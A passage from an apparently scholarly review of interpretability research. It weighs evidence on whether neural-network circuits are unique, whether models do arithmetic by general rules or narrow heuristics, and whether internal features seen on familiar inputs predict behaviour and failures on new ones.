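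Both studies could be right, since circuits can share a mechanism and still fail on different prompts. That would make failures harder to predict, because many of a circuit's mistakes result from the search removing parts of the model. The full model may not make those mistakes, so a single circuit is a poor guide to which prompts the model will get wrong.

### Close decisions

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied individual neurons and found that the number of alternative circuits may depend on how confident the model is. The model was given questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the answer is Scar. When Yavuz replaced the activations of twelve chosen neurons with those from the question of who the main character is, the model answered "Simba" instead. Doing the same with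 twelve random neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of twelve neurons on up to eleven questions in each of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed it, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

Yavuz measures confidence by the margin, the logit of the right answer minus that of the alternative. Such separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. The finding is tentative because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.

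The neurons' effects roughly add up, which may explain the pattern. Suppose four neurons each lower the margin by 1.2. If the margin is 2, any two of them change the answer, so the four form two separate pairs, either of which is enough. If the margin is 4, it takes all four. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, so separate subsets can be parts of one mechanism, each large enough to change the answer when the margin is small.

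### The dispute over group operations

Different teams sometimes propose rival explanations, as they have for networks trained on group operations. A group operation combines two elements of a set into a third, as in adding two numbers modulo 113 or carrying out one rearrangement of five objects after another. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued that these networks represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that networks trained on rearrangements sort the rearrangements into classes, such as all those that move the first object to third place, and work out the answer from the classes it must belong to.

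*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* found both accounts partly right and described structure that both had missed. Each team had therefore described part of one mechanism, though it took a third analysis to show this. This is a milder problem than the one in the XOR network, where complete explanations compete. Mahale reports that Lan and colleagues use a case of this kind, in which a third paper found two conflicting papers both partly correct, to argue for common auditing standards.

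### Proposed remedies

One response is to keep only the parts of a circuit that survive changes in the data. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete examples at random from the dataset that defines a behaviour, run an existing search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component stays in the circuit if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs. If each example has probability p of deletion, the decision to keep a component is guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, to stay the same after up to

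r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ)/log p⌋

changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example and the brackets mean rounding down. For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues mostly use τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6. This gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. Larger datasets allow much stronger guarantees, of up to 59 changes.

The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and at least as accurate. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they matched the ordinary circuits' perfect accuracy with 58% fewer connections. On a set of difficult photographs, certified circuits for an image classifier were 94% accurate, ordinary circuits 60%, and the full classifier 7%. This is a problem for predicting the classifier's failures, because the circuits succeed on photographs where the classifier fails. The test is also lenient, because a crocodile circuit is tested only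 on crocodiles and would score well even if it favoured "crocodile" for every picture.

Most of the neurons that certification dropped from the circuit for digital watches respond to things like hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues count this as removing spurious cues. But if the classifier relies on wrists, an explanation of its mistakes has to include those neurons. The guarantee also doesn't show that the circuit is unique. If a network contains two copies of a mechanism and the search always finds the same one, certification will confirm that copy without revealing the other.

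Makou and colleagues recommend running a search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select. Keeping only the connections that appear in every condition is too strict. In their largest model, those connections reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, probably because different runs had found different routes for the same step. A majority rule worked well for circuits found by one method, but it is less promising across methods, given how little Mahale's circuits had in common.

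Choosing the simplest explanation, as Lewis's account of laws might suggest, did not leave only one candidate in the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues ask whether it would be reasonable to reject a quite different explanation because it needs one more neuron. They prefer to combine several criteria. An explanation should account for the parts of the network it leaves out as well as those it includes, and it should pass independent kinds of test. This would eliminate some candidates, but nobody has shown that it would eliminate all but one.

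### Several bases for one disposition

Lewis's analysis of dispositions requires an object to have at least one intrinsic property that would help cause the response, but it allows for several. For example, a door with two bolts is disposed to stay shut when someone pushes it, and either bolt would be enough. Someone who pushed the door with only the first bolt removed, then with only the second removed, would conclude that neither mattered. Ablating one component at a time can mislead researchers in the same way.

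How much this harms prediction depends on what the researcher got wrong. Suppose one bolt is plastic and the other steel, and she has found only the plastic one. She will predict that the door opens in a fire, but the steel bolt will hold it shut. As long as the two bolts don't interfere with each other, missing one can cause only false alarms. The error is worse if the door has a single plastic bolt and she takes it for steel because her tests fit both materials. She will then predict that the door stays shut in a fire, when it will actually open.

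Having several explanations can also be harmless when they are equivalent. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different terms but predict the same experimental results. They also consider the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable as long as each allows prediction and control. This is reasonable if the predictions cover every input that matters. All 85 circuits in the XOR network give the right answer for all four inputs, so choosing the wrong circuit can't cause a mistaken prediction unless somebody damages the network or gives it an input outside those four, such as 0.5.

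The counting and nesting rules also make identical predictions for familiar strings, but one of them is wrong for `())(`. A researcher with two explanations can look for an input for which their predictions differ and run the network on it. If the predictions differ only for strings longer than forty brackets, the choice between the explanations doesn't matter to someone who never uses strings that long.

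## Whether a regularity comes from one general rule or many narrow ones

The rival explanations of the XOR network were short. But a network could also behave regularly with no short explanation, if its right answers come from thousands of narrow rules that each cover a few inputs.

Two adding machines that have passed every test so far may work differently. One adds column by column, carries where necessary and has room for three digits. The other contains thousands of rules such as "if both numbers are about 40, the answer is about 80" and "if the last digits are 6 and 8, the answer ends in 4". Someone who understands the first machine can predict that it will fail on sums with four-digit answers. The second fails wherever it lacks the necessary rules or its rules give too much support to a wrong answer. Such sums could be anywhere, and studying one rule doesn't reveal where the others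 are weak.

Researchers have proposed both kinds of explanation for how language models do arithmetic, in some cases for the same model.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) analysed how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". These models process a number like 226 as a single token rather than digit by digit. Using patching, they found that in Llama3-8B a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer.

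The circuit had a faithfulness of 96%. This figure is based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, so the circuit scores nearly the maximum even when it gives a wrong answer, as long as the right answer's logit is close to the highest.

An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

output = Σ aₙvₙ

where aₙ is the activation of neuron n and vₙ is the fixed list of numbers that the neuron contributes when active. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to keep faithfulness high. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of these neurons is active. One responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to simpler patterns, such as an even first number. A program matched 91% of the important neurons to patterns of this kind.

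Rules like these can combine to pick out an exact answer, even though each is weak alone. Suppose one neuron supports answers from 150 to 180, another supports answers from 140 to 165, and a third supports every number ending in 8. Only 158 gets support from all three, and it is the answer to 226 − 68. Nikankin and colleagues call such a set of rules a "bag of heuristics". This isn't memorisation, since there are about half a million sums with answers up to 1,000 and only 3,200 neurons that are important for addition.

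Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the prompts that pattern covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy less on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues also examined training snapshots of Pythia-6.9B. In every snapshot that could do arithmetic, removing the 25 neurons per layer most relevant to a prompt reduced accuracy to almost zero. They therefore found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, or that a general algorithm took over later, as happens in grokking.

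They then tried to explain the model's mistakes by comparing 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. More rules applied to the failed prompts, not fewer as they had suspected, but together those rules gave the right answer slightly less support. Total support is a weak basis for forecasting mistakes, because measuring it requires running the model on the prompt, which already reveals the model's answer.

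### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Nikankin and colleagues had also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, these models use a version of the Clock, the algorithm that adds by rotation. They approximate the activation for a number a with nine functions:

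a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The sines and cosines place the number on four circles. For example, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 2 shows whether the number is even. The first function adds a straight line, and a circle combined with a line makes a helix. The line alone would be too imprecise. Adding positions along it correctly solved less than 20% of sums with answers below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% right.

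To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and replaced the activation for its first number with the nine-function approximation for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the new sum's answer by 7.21. Using the different number's real activation raised it by 8.34, and using an approximation built from nine powers of that number raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect.

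When GPT-J adds two numbers, attention heads copy the helices that represent them to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. If the model computes every sum this way, it has something like a general rule. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't work out how the MLPs combine the two helices, so their evidence covers the inputs and output of that step but not the step itself.

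The helix helps to explain GPT-J's mistakes. When the model gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. An idealised calculation shows why. If each circle has equal weight and we ignore the line, a candidate that differs from the right answer by d scores cos(2πd/T) on the circle with period T:

| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
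| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Off by 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Off by 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| Off by 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

Numbers that are 10 apart fall at the same point on three of the four circles, so a little noise is enough to make the model choose the wrong one. Kantamneni and Tegmark also considered whether the model was failing to carry. If so, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to more than 10, but they were not.

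### Whether the accounts conflict

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers such as 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, while the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the paths give 95.

In this account and both earlier ones, the model can get the last digit right and the approximate size slightly wrong, so we would expect answers that are off by 10. We therefore can't use GPT-J's typical mistake to tell which account is correct. The results of removing neurons are also less decisive than they seem, because a neuron that follows the circle with period 10 is most active for sums with a particular last digit. Removing it would hurt those sums most even if the model were using the Clock.

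Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to describe the same neurons. The remaining question is whether the neurons build a shared intermediate result or each contribute directly to the answer. The evidence for a shared result is good in GPT-J. At some layers, replacing the activation at the last position with a nine-function helix for the sum worked better than using a 27-number summary of the activation. The evidence is weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which Kantamneni and Tegmark think probably uses a modified algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues concentrated on its close relative Llama3-8B, so each team may be right about the model it studied most.

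The tasks also differed, since Nikankin and colleagues included all four operations and numbers up to 1,000. The helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same size on integer division and on multiplying by 1.5. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, so its general rule for addition may apply only to numbers up to 99.

Later research hasn't settled the question. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found that models do better on sums written in words when they use the same units as for sums written in digits, but the researchers say they can't infer what those units compute. Beckmann and Queloz expect principled mechanisms and cruder heuristics to coexist in a single model. They think we should ask which of the two handles a given task, rather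 than which one language models have in general.

### The inductive-bias probe

Kepler could predict where Mars would be without knowing Newton's law of gravitation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

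Their test relies on the fact that a few examples always fit many different functions. A network that learns from them must favour some functions over others, and this tendency is its inductive bias. If the orbit network had acquired Newtonian mechanics, it should favour functions of the quantities that matter in Newtonian mechanics. The probe has five steps:

1. Choose a world model, which assigns a state to every input.
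2. Create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Train a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Run all the copies on the same new inputs.
5. Check whether their predictions depend only on the state.

A simpler experiment from the same study shows how this works. A walker starts on the first of five squares in a row and moves left, moves right or stays put. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right" both end on the second square, so they lead to the same state. Each dataset gives every square a random label, 0 or 1. A network that keeps track of the square should give both sequences the same label, whatever that label is. Vafa and colleagues calculate two scores:

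respecting state = P(same prediction, given the same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction, given different states)

Measuring both whether a network respects state and whether it distinguishes states is necessary, because a network that always predicts 0 respects every state but distinguishes none. Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on these walks scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, even though its top predicted move was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

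For the orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues trained 100 copies of the network on 100 examples each and compared their predictions with those of a simple model that received the true state. The network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They also trained the network to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The correct law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they ran the same search on predictions from a method that was given the true state and averaged the most similar known cases, it found the correct law every time.

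Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used separate heuristics for different samples. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a formula search returns a formula even when the predictions are mostly noise. The results show that the network predicted forces badly, but not that it contains five laws.

### Objections to the orbit result

One objection is that the extra training may destroy what it is supposed to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) reports a repeat of the solar-system experiment. After the extra training, the predicted forces on Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true ones, as if the sun were pushing the planet away. A probe that left the network unchanged gave correlations above 0.85 for the same planets.

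The result suggests that the network contained information about force all along, but it does not suggest that the network used it. Vafa and colleagues were asking a different question, which was what a network contributes when it learns a new task. Their test is useful to someone who plans to adapt a network, but it is less informative about how the original network will behave.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The tokens start with random embeddings, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. After training, the best linear map from embeddings to coordinates accounted for only 86% of the variation. A network can't calculate an inverse-square force without accurate distances. But the distances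 might be available in a non-linear form, and the network's accurate predictions suggest that it has usable positions in some form.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, with some noise added to stop small errors from building up. They then used linear probes to look for the force on the planet and for the shape of its ellipse:

| Positions the network can use | Variation explained: force | Variation explained: ellipse |
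|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. With two, it has little choice but to calculate the force. For short time steps Δt, the next position is approximately

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_before + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity, the only quantity on the right that the network doesn't already have.

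In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and a network that followed Kepler's rule would have made no mistakes. Such a network would have one general rule, and we can name its limit: its predictions would go wrong if a second heavy planet disturbed the orbit. This possibility weakens the inference that a network that hasn't learned Newton's law has learned a collection of heuristics. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method tests only for a world model specified beforehand.

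But Liu and colleagues haven't shown that the original network is Keplerian. Their own networks had an easier task, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. They conjecture that only a Newtonian network would generalise to radically new situations, but they did not test this. On orbits like those in training, the Keplerian networks made more accurate long-range predictions than the Newtonian ones.

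### Othello

Kenneth Li and colleagues could both read and edit the board in their Othello network's activations, but this does not necessarily mean that such a network works out the board and then applies the rules of the game. According to Nikankin and colleagues, a separate 2024 analysis found that an Othello network predicts legal moves using many heuristics.

Vafa and colleagues tested their own Othello networks with the inductive-bias probe. Their transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time. On the probe, the transformer scored 0.70 for respecting the state of the board and 0.62 for distinguishing states, while a transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network was worse at distinguishing boards that allow the same next moves (0.46) than boards that allow different ones (0.63).

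So the network may recover only as much of the board as it needs for the next move. This can't be the whole explanation, because boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later. The study's other results make the low scores harder to interpret. When Vafa and colleagues trained both transformers to judge which colour had more discs, the one already trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy and the other 75.4%. Training on the game had evidently given the network useful information about the whole board. The probe's scores also depend on how many examples each copy gets. Increasing the number from 10 to 500 lowered the trained transformer's score for respecting state from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its score for distinguishing state from 0.36 to 0.85.

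Being able to read the board from the network doesn't show how the network computed it, so the network could still be using heuristics. It could have separate rules for each square, such as "if someone played B4 after C4, the disc on C4 has probably changed colour", while later layers use the resulting board in a general way. If a rare sequence of moves had no suitable rule, one square would be wrong, and so would any predicted move that depended on it. GPT-J could similarly use many narrow rules to build the helix and a general method to turn it into an answer.

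### Experiments that could decide

Interchange interventions could test the two halves of such a process separately. Suppose a researcher takes the helix for 47 from the model's computation of 12 + 35 and puts it into the computation of 80 + 9. If the model answers 47, and similar swaps work for every pair of sums, then the later layers treat a total the same way whichever sum produced it. To test the earlier layers, she could compare different sums with the same total. If 12 + 35 produces an accurate helix for 47 but 13 + 34 does not, and the failures follow no pattern, the helix probably comes from narrow rules.

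Researchers who train their own networks would learn more by withholding a whole region of inputs than by withholding a random sample. Nanda and colleagues trained their modular addition network on a random 30% of the possible questions, so most of the others had close neighbours in the training set. Rules for particular ranges might have covered many of them. A more severe test would leave out every sum with a first number in the sixties and a second in the thirties. A network with a general rule should still get these right, but if the network relied on narrow rules, nothing in training would have produced one for that region.

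A map of a model's mistakes is also useful, though it may match neither of the imaginary adding machines. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that all three of their models did worse on larger numbers. They trace this in GPT-J to a slight preference for smaller answers, which makes the model more likely to pick the candidate 10 below the right one. So a noisy general rule can fail more often as the numbers grow, with no definite point at which it stops working. Someone who understands the helix can predict that GPT-J is less reliable on 87 + 95 than on 12 + 35, and that the likeliest wrong answer to 87 + 95 is 172, but not whether the model will get that sum wrong.

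## Whether internals seen on familiar inputs predict behaviour on new ones

As GPT-J's sums illustrate, "predicting failure" can mean predicting which rule a network follows, whether a particular answer is right, or which inputs will cause mistakes. An internal sign that helps with one of these predictions may be useless for the others.

### Whether explanations carry over

All such forecasts assume that findings from familiar inputs still hold on new ones, and the early evidence on this was mixed. In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues simplified trained networks to make them easier to interpret. The simplified versions matched the originals on familiar data but diverged on new data, so an explanation based on a simplified version could be accurate for familiar inputs and wrong for others.

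In 2024, Jatin Nainani and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit on altered prompts, including some that repeat both names. In the published description, the circuit works by discarding the repeated name, a rule that gives no answer for these prompts. The circuit still worked on them, with the same heads and some extra connections, so the description of what those heads do did not carry over to the new prompts.

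*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability can help evaluate models only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The paper cites a feature for refusing requests, which researchers had found with a sparse autoencoder on chat-formatted text. The feature did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text.

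Their hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A model that translates English into Spanish has to give "doctor" a gender. Suppose every doctor in its training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the translation masculine could be responding to "doctor", which would be a bias, or to "male", which would be correct. Experiments on familiar sentences can't distinguish these explanations because the two features always occur together, but a sentence about a male nurse could.

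Biderman and colleagues mention a more encouraging result by Curt Tigges and colleagues, who found that high-level mechanisms were consistent across training snapshots and model sizes. This is evidence of transfer between models, but a mechanism found in every model could still fail on the same new inputs in each.

### Forecasting which rule a network follows

Li and colleagues tested such a forecast directly in their bracket experiment. Their 270 transformers had one, two or three layers and differed in the number of heads, the weight decay and the random seeds, with 15 networks for each combination of settings. All learned to classify at least 99% of familiar strings correctly.

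The researchers then gave each network 1,000 new strings with equal counts in a wrong order. A counting network accepts all of these strings and a nesting network rejects them all, so the share that a network rejects indicates its rule. The networks fell into three clusters:

| Cluster | New strings rejected | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | almost none | most one-layer networks and some three-layer ones |
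| Nesting | most | two-layer and three-layer networks |
| First symbol | about 55% | 18 one-layer networks without weight decay |

Nobody designed the data with the third cluster in mind. Its 18 networks accept a new string if it starts with an opening bracket and reject it otherwise. On familiar strings, this rule would accept everything it should, but also half of the strings it should reject. It would score only about 75%, so the networks can't have been using it there.

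Li and colleagues think the first-symbol rule belongs to a leftover circuit, which a network needs early in training and later learns to suppress, and that the suppression works on familiar strings but fails on new ones. As evidence, they found that one-layer networks that ended up counting had often behaved like first-symbol networks earlier in training. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded parts, also ended up counting. If they are right, a circuit with no detectable effect on familiar inputs can determine what a network does on new ones.

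Even the networks in the nesting cluster do not follow the nesting rule perfectly. Only three of the 270 networks rejected every new string. The forecast therefore predicts only which rule a network roughly follows, and the network may still make some mistakes when the forecast is correct.

To make the forecast, Li and colleagues looked at attention from the end of the string, where the network gives its verdict. They call a position j a violation if the string has had more closing than opening brackets by then, or o(j) < c(j) in the earlier notation. In `()))`, for example, the third and fourth positions are violations. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold t separates the two kinds of position, so that either

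attention to j ≥ t exactly when o(j) < c(j)

or

attention to j ≥ t exactly when o(j) ≥ c(j)

They counted a head as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. Among the two-layer and three-layer networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. But 32% of the networks that rejected more than half of them had no such head. So finding a hierarchical head is good evidence of nesting, but not finding one is much weaker evidence of counting.

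On networks with unfamiliar settings, a second predictor did slightly better than the hierarchical heads, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.73. It used five general statistics of attention, such as where attention is centred and how much falls on the last tenth of the string, none of which involves nesting. This makes it harder to credit the forecast to an understanding of the heads. But the second predictor had the advantage of learning from networks whose rule Li and colleagues already knew. The search for hierarchical heads was based on what a nesting network would need to represent, and it could in principle guide a forecast about a single network.

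### A second test on English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions. For instance, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this answer. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. The rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

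The 79 models differed essentially only in their random seeds. Li and colleagues looked in the first three layers for a head that puts more than 20% of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the question begins. The head had to do this on at least 80% of familiar sentences, and 59 models had one. The published precision and recall imply that about 76% of these 59 favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 40% of the other 20. The AUROC was 0.76.

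This evidence is useful but supports a weaker conclusion than the head's name, "Main Auxiliary-Detecting", suggests. In every familiar sentence, the main clause's auxiliary is also the first one. A head that detects the first auxiliary would pass the same test, just as the neuron in the translation example could be responding to "doctor" or to "male". That may be why roughly a quarter of the models with the head still favoured the wrong rule.

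### What ablation adds

Li and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical heads in the bracket networks help carry out the nesting rule by making every head attend evenly to all earlier positions. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed behaviour on new strings a lot. The effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for this change on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

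The effect of ablation on new strings depended on the kind of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last position is a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. Networks with violation-detecting heads rejected fewer new strings after ablation, which suggests that these heads support the nesting rule. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more, although both kinds of head were about equally good signs of nesting.

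The contrast appears when Li and colleagues classify the heads by their behaviour on new strings. A forecaster would have only their behaviour on familiar strings. When Li and colleagues use that to classify the heads, in an appendix, ablating either kind tends to weaken the nesting rule. Some heads behave differently on the two sets. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violations on new ones.

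The heads that a forecaster could identify in advance therefore tended to support the rule they predicted. The opposite finding applies to heads that researchers could identify only after seeing the new strings, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears that forecasters can ignore causes. It still shows that a head can predict a rule without supporting it, and that familiar strings are a poor basis for judging what a head does.

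On the English questions, ablating the heads changed behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues therefore describe the bracket result as proof that such a conflict can exist, not as a general rule.

### Checking a single answer

Huang and colleagues tested two ways of using a known mechanism to check whether a language model's answer is right. They ran most of the tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both methods first use distributed alignment search to find where the model stores an intermediate result.

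The first method is called counterfactual simulation. Suppose a new prompt introduces Li Bai and Du Fu, then has Li Bai give somebody a book. The model answers "Du Fu", the second name. If the model follows the algorithm, it should have stored "second" as the position of the answer. A researcher copies the stored value into a prompt about Mary and John that the model is known to answer correctly. If the value means "second", the model should now give the second name of that pair, whichever name was correct before the copy.

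The researcher repeats this with k verified prompts, which are prompts that the model answers correctly. In one version of the method, the score is

(1/k) · (number of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer)

A low score means the answer to the new prompt does not fit the value the model stored, so the model probably produced it some other way. Calculating the score doesn't require knowing the right answer.

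The second method, value probing, takes less compute. A researcher trains a classifier to distinguish the possible stored values, here "first" and "second", on prompts that the model answers correctly. The score for a new prompt is the probability that the classifier gives to the more likely value. An activation that doesn't clearly fit either value suggests that the answer may be wrong.

Huang and colleagues applied both methods to five tasks, each with two altered versions that lowered the model's accuracy without changing what it had to work out. They compared them with the probability the model gave its own answer and with ordinary probes trained to recognise right answers. Each test set contained as many wrong answers as right ones. These are the AUROCs for four of the ten altered versions, using the best variant of each method:

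| Task and alteration | Model's accuracy | Model's confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price within a range; new currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object; Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Multiple choice; misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Pretending not to know Harry Potter; reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

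Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten versions, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The gains were smaller where researchers knew less about the mechanism. For the multiple-choice questions, which cover subjects from algebra to international law, they had only an account of how the model selects an option. On the unaltered questions, the model's confidence scored slightly higher than counterfactual simulation (0.81 against 0.79).

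Another test increased the difficulty in stages. The model had to name a city's country after seeing two examples, both from the same country. With two Vietnamese cities as examples, its accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, but with two Surinamese cities it fell to 72%. The AUROC of the best confidence measure was 0.93 with the Vietnamese examples and 0.74 with the Surinamese ones, while that of counterfactual simulation was 0.93 with both. Counterfactual simulation therefore worked just as well in the harder case, at least on a task with a simple intermediate result.

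Accuracy fell most, from 98% to 71%, when the indirect-object task was reworded as a question about which character receives the object. On this version, the probe at the last token scored 0.44, worse than guessing, and the model's confidence scored 0.65. Value probing scored 0.81, although it was usually one of the weaker methods.

### Whether causal features are better predictors

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably predict how it will behave. Their main comparison doesn't test this claim in isolation, because counterfactual simulation and the probes differ in method as well as in the locations they examine. A fairer comparison uses the same kind of probe at two locations, one that carries the intermediate result and one that carries background information.

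The probe at the causal location was clearly better in seven of the ten altered versions. In two there was almost no difference, and in the reworded indirect-object task the background probe scored higher, 0.75 against 0.67. A causal role therefore seems to be a good but imperfect guide to where to look. The reworded task also reduced the model's performance the most, but one result is not enough to show whether that is a pattern.

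Huang and colleagues also found that a feature can have a causal role without being useful for predicting whether the model will answer correctly. In general, locations where swaps had the predicted effect more often were better for predicting correctness. But some early layers had strong causal effects and little predictive value. Probably the model computes the intermediate result correctly at that stage whether or not its final answer is right, so checking that result does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

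The apparent conflict with Li and colleagues, who found signs that predicted a rule well but sometimes worked against it, comes from a difference in what the two studies compare. Huang and colleagues compare one model's answers to different prompts. A feature the model doesn't use may correlate with correct answers on familiar prompts, but nothing ensures that the correlation holds when the prompts change. Li and colleagues compare many networks. A by-product of learning the nesting rule can show which networks learned it, even if the networks don't use it.

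The causal tests also differ, in that Huang and colleagues insert a specific value and check for a specific answer, whereas Li and colleagues remove all the attention patterns at once. If a network has a backup for a working part, removing that part may leave the answer unchanged, while inserting a different value into it may still change the answer. Swapping values in the bracket networks would help show whether the sign-matching heads carry information that the networks use.

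For now, the results are compatible. Causal evidence is valuable for checking one model's answers, but less essential when researchers can study hundreds of networks.

### Arithmetic in digits and words

de Varda and colleagues tried to predict correct answers from a circuit without knowing what the circuit computes. They gave 13 models 2,000 additions and subtractions in four formats, such as "44 + 22 =" and "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". The models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters and came from six families. All of them did much better with digits than with words.

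For each sum, the researchers also used a version with the signs reversed, such as 44 − 22. They estimated how much each MLP unit at the end of the prompt contributes to the model's preference for its answer to the first version over its answer to the second. This is a form of attribution patching, the fast approximation behind some automated circuit searches. Because it uses the model's own answers, it needs no answer key. The 1% of units with the highest average contribution on sums in digits formed the numeric circuit. The researchers then measured how far this circuit overlapped with the circuit for each other format:

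| Format | Median accuracy | Shared units, as a share of the two circuits' combined units | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 14.5% | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 7.8% | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 6.9% | 0.47 (not significant) |

The formats with more overlap were easier, and at least in English and Spanish, models with more overlap were more accurate. However, there were only three formats and 13 models, and some third factor could give more capable models both more overlap and better accuracy.

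The predictions for individual sums are better evidence. To measure how much a sum engages the numeric circuit, de Varda and colleagues added up the contributions of the circuit's units:

loading = Σ (estimated contribution of unit u), over all units u in the numeric circuit

Higher loading was associated with correct answers in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The researchers also replaced the circuit's activations directly, to check that the approximation had not produced this result. The sums most affected tended to be those the model got right, and this link was much stronger for the circuit than for random units.

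Accuracy was close to zero when loading was low, and when loading was high the answer was more likely to be right but still uncertain. De Varda and colleagues infer that they can predict failure more confidently than success. In Italian, though, most models fail on nearly everything, so always predicting failure would be right in most cases.

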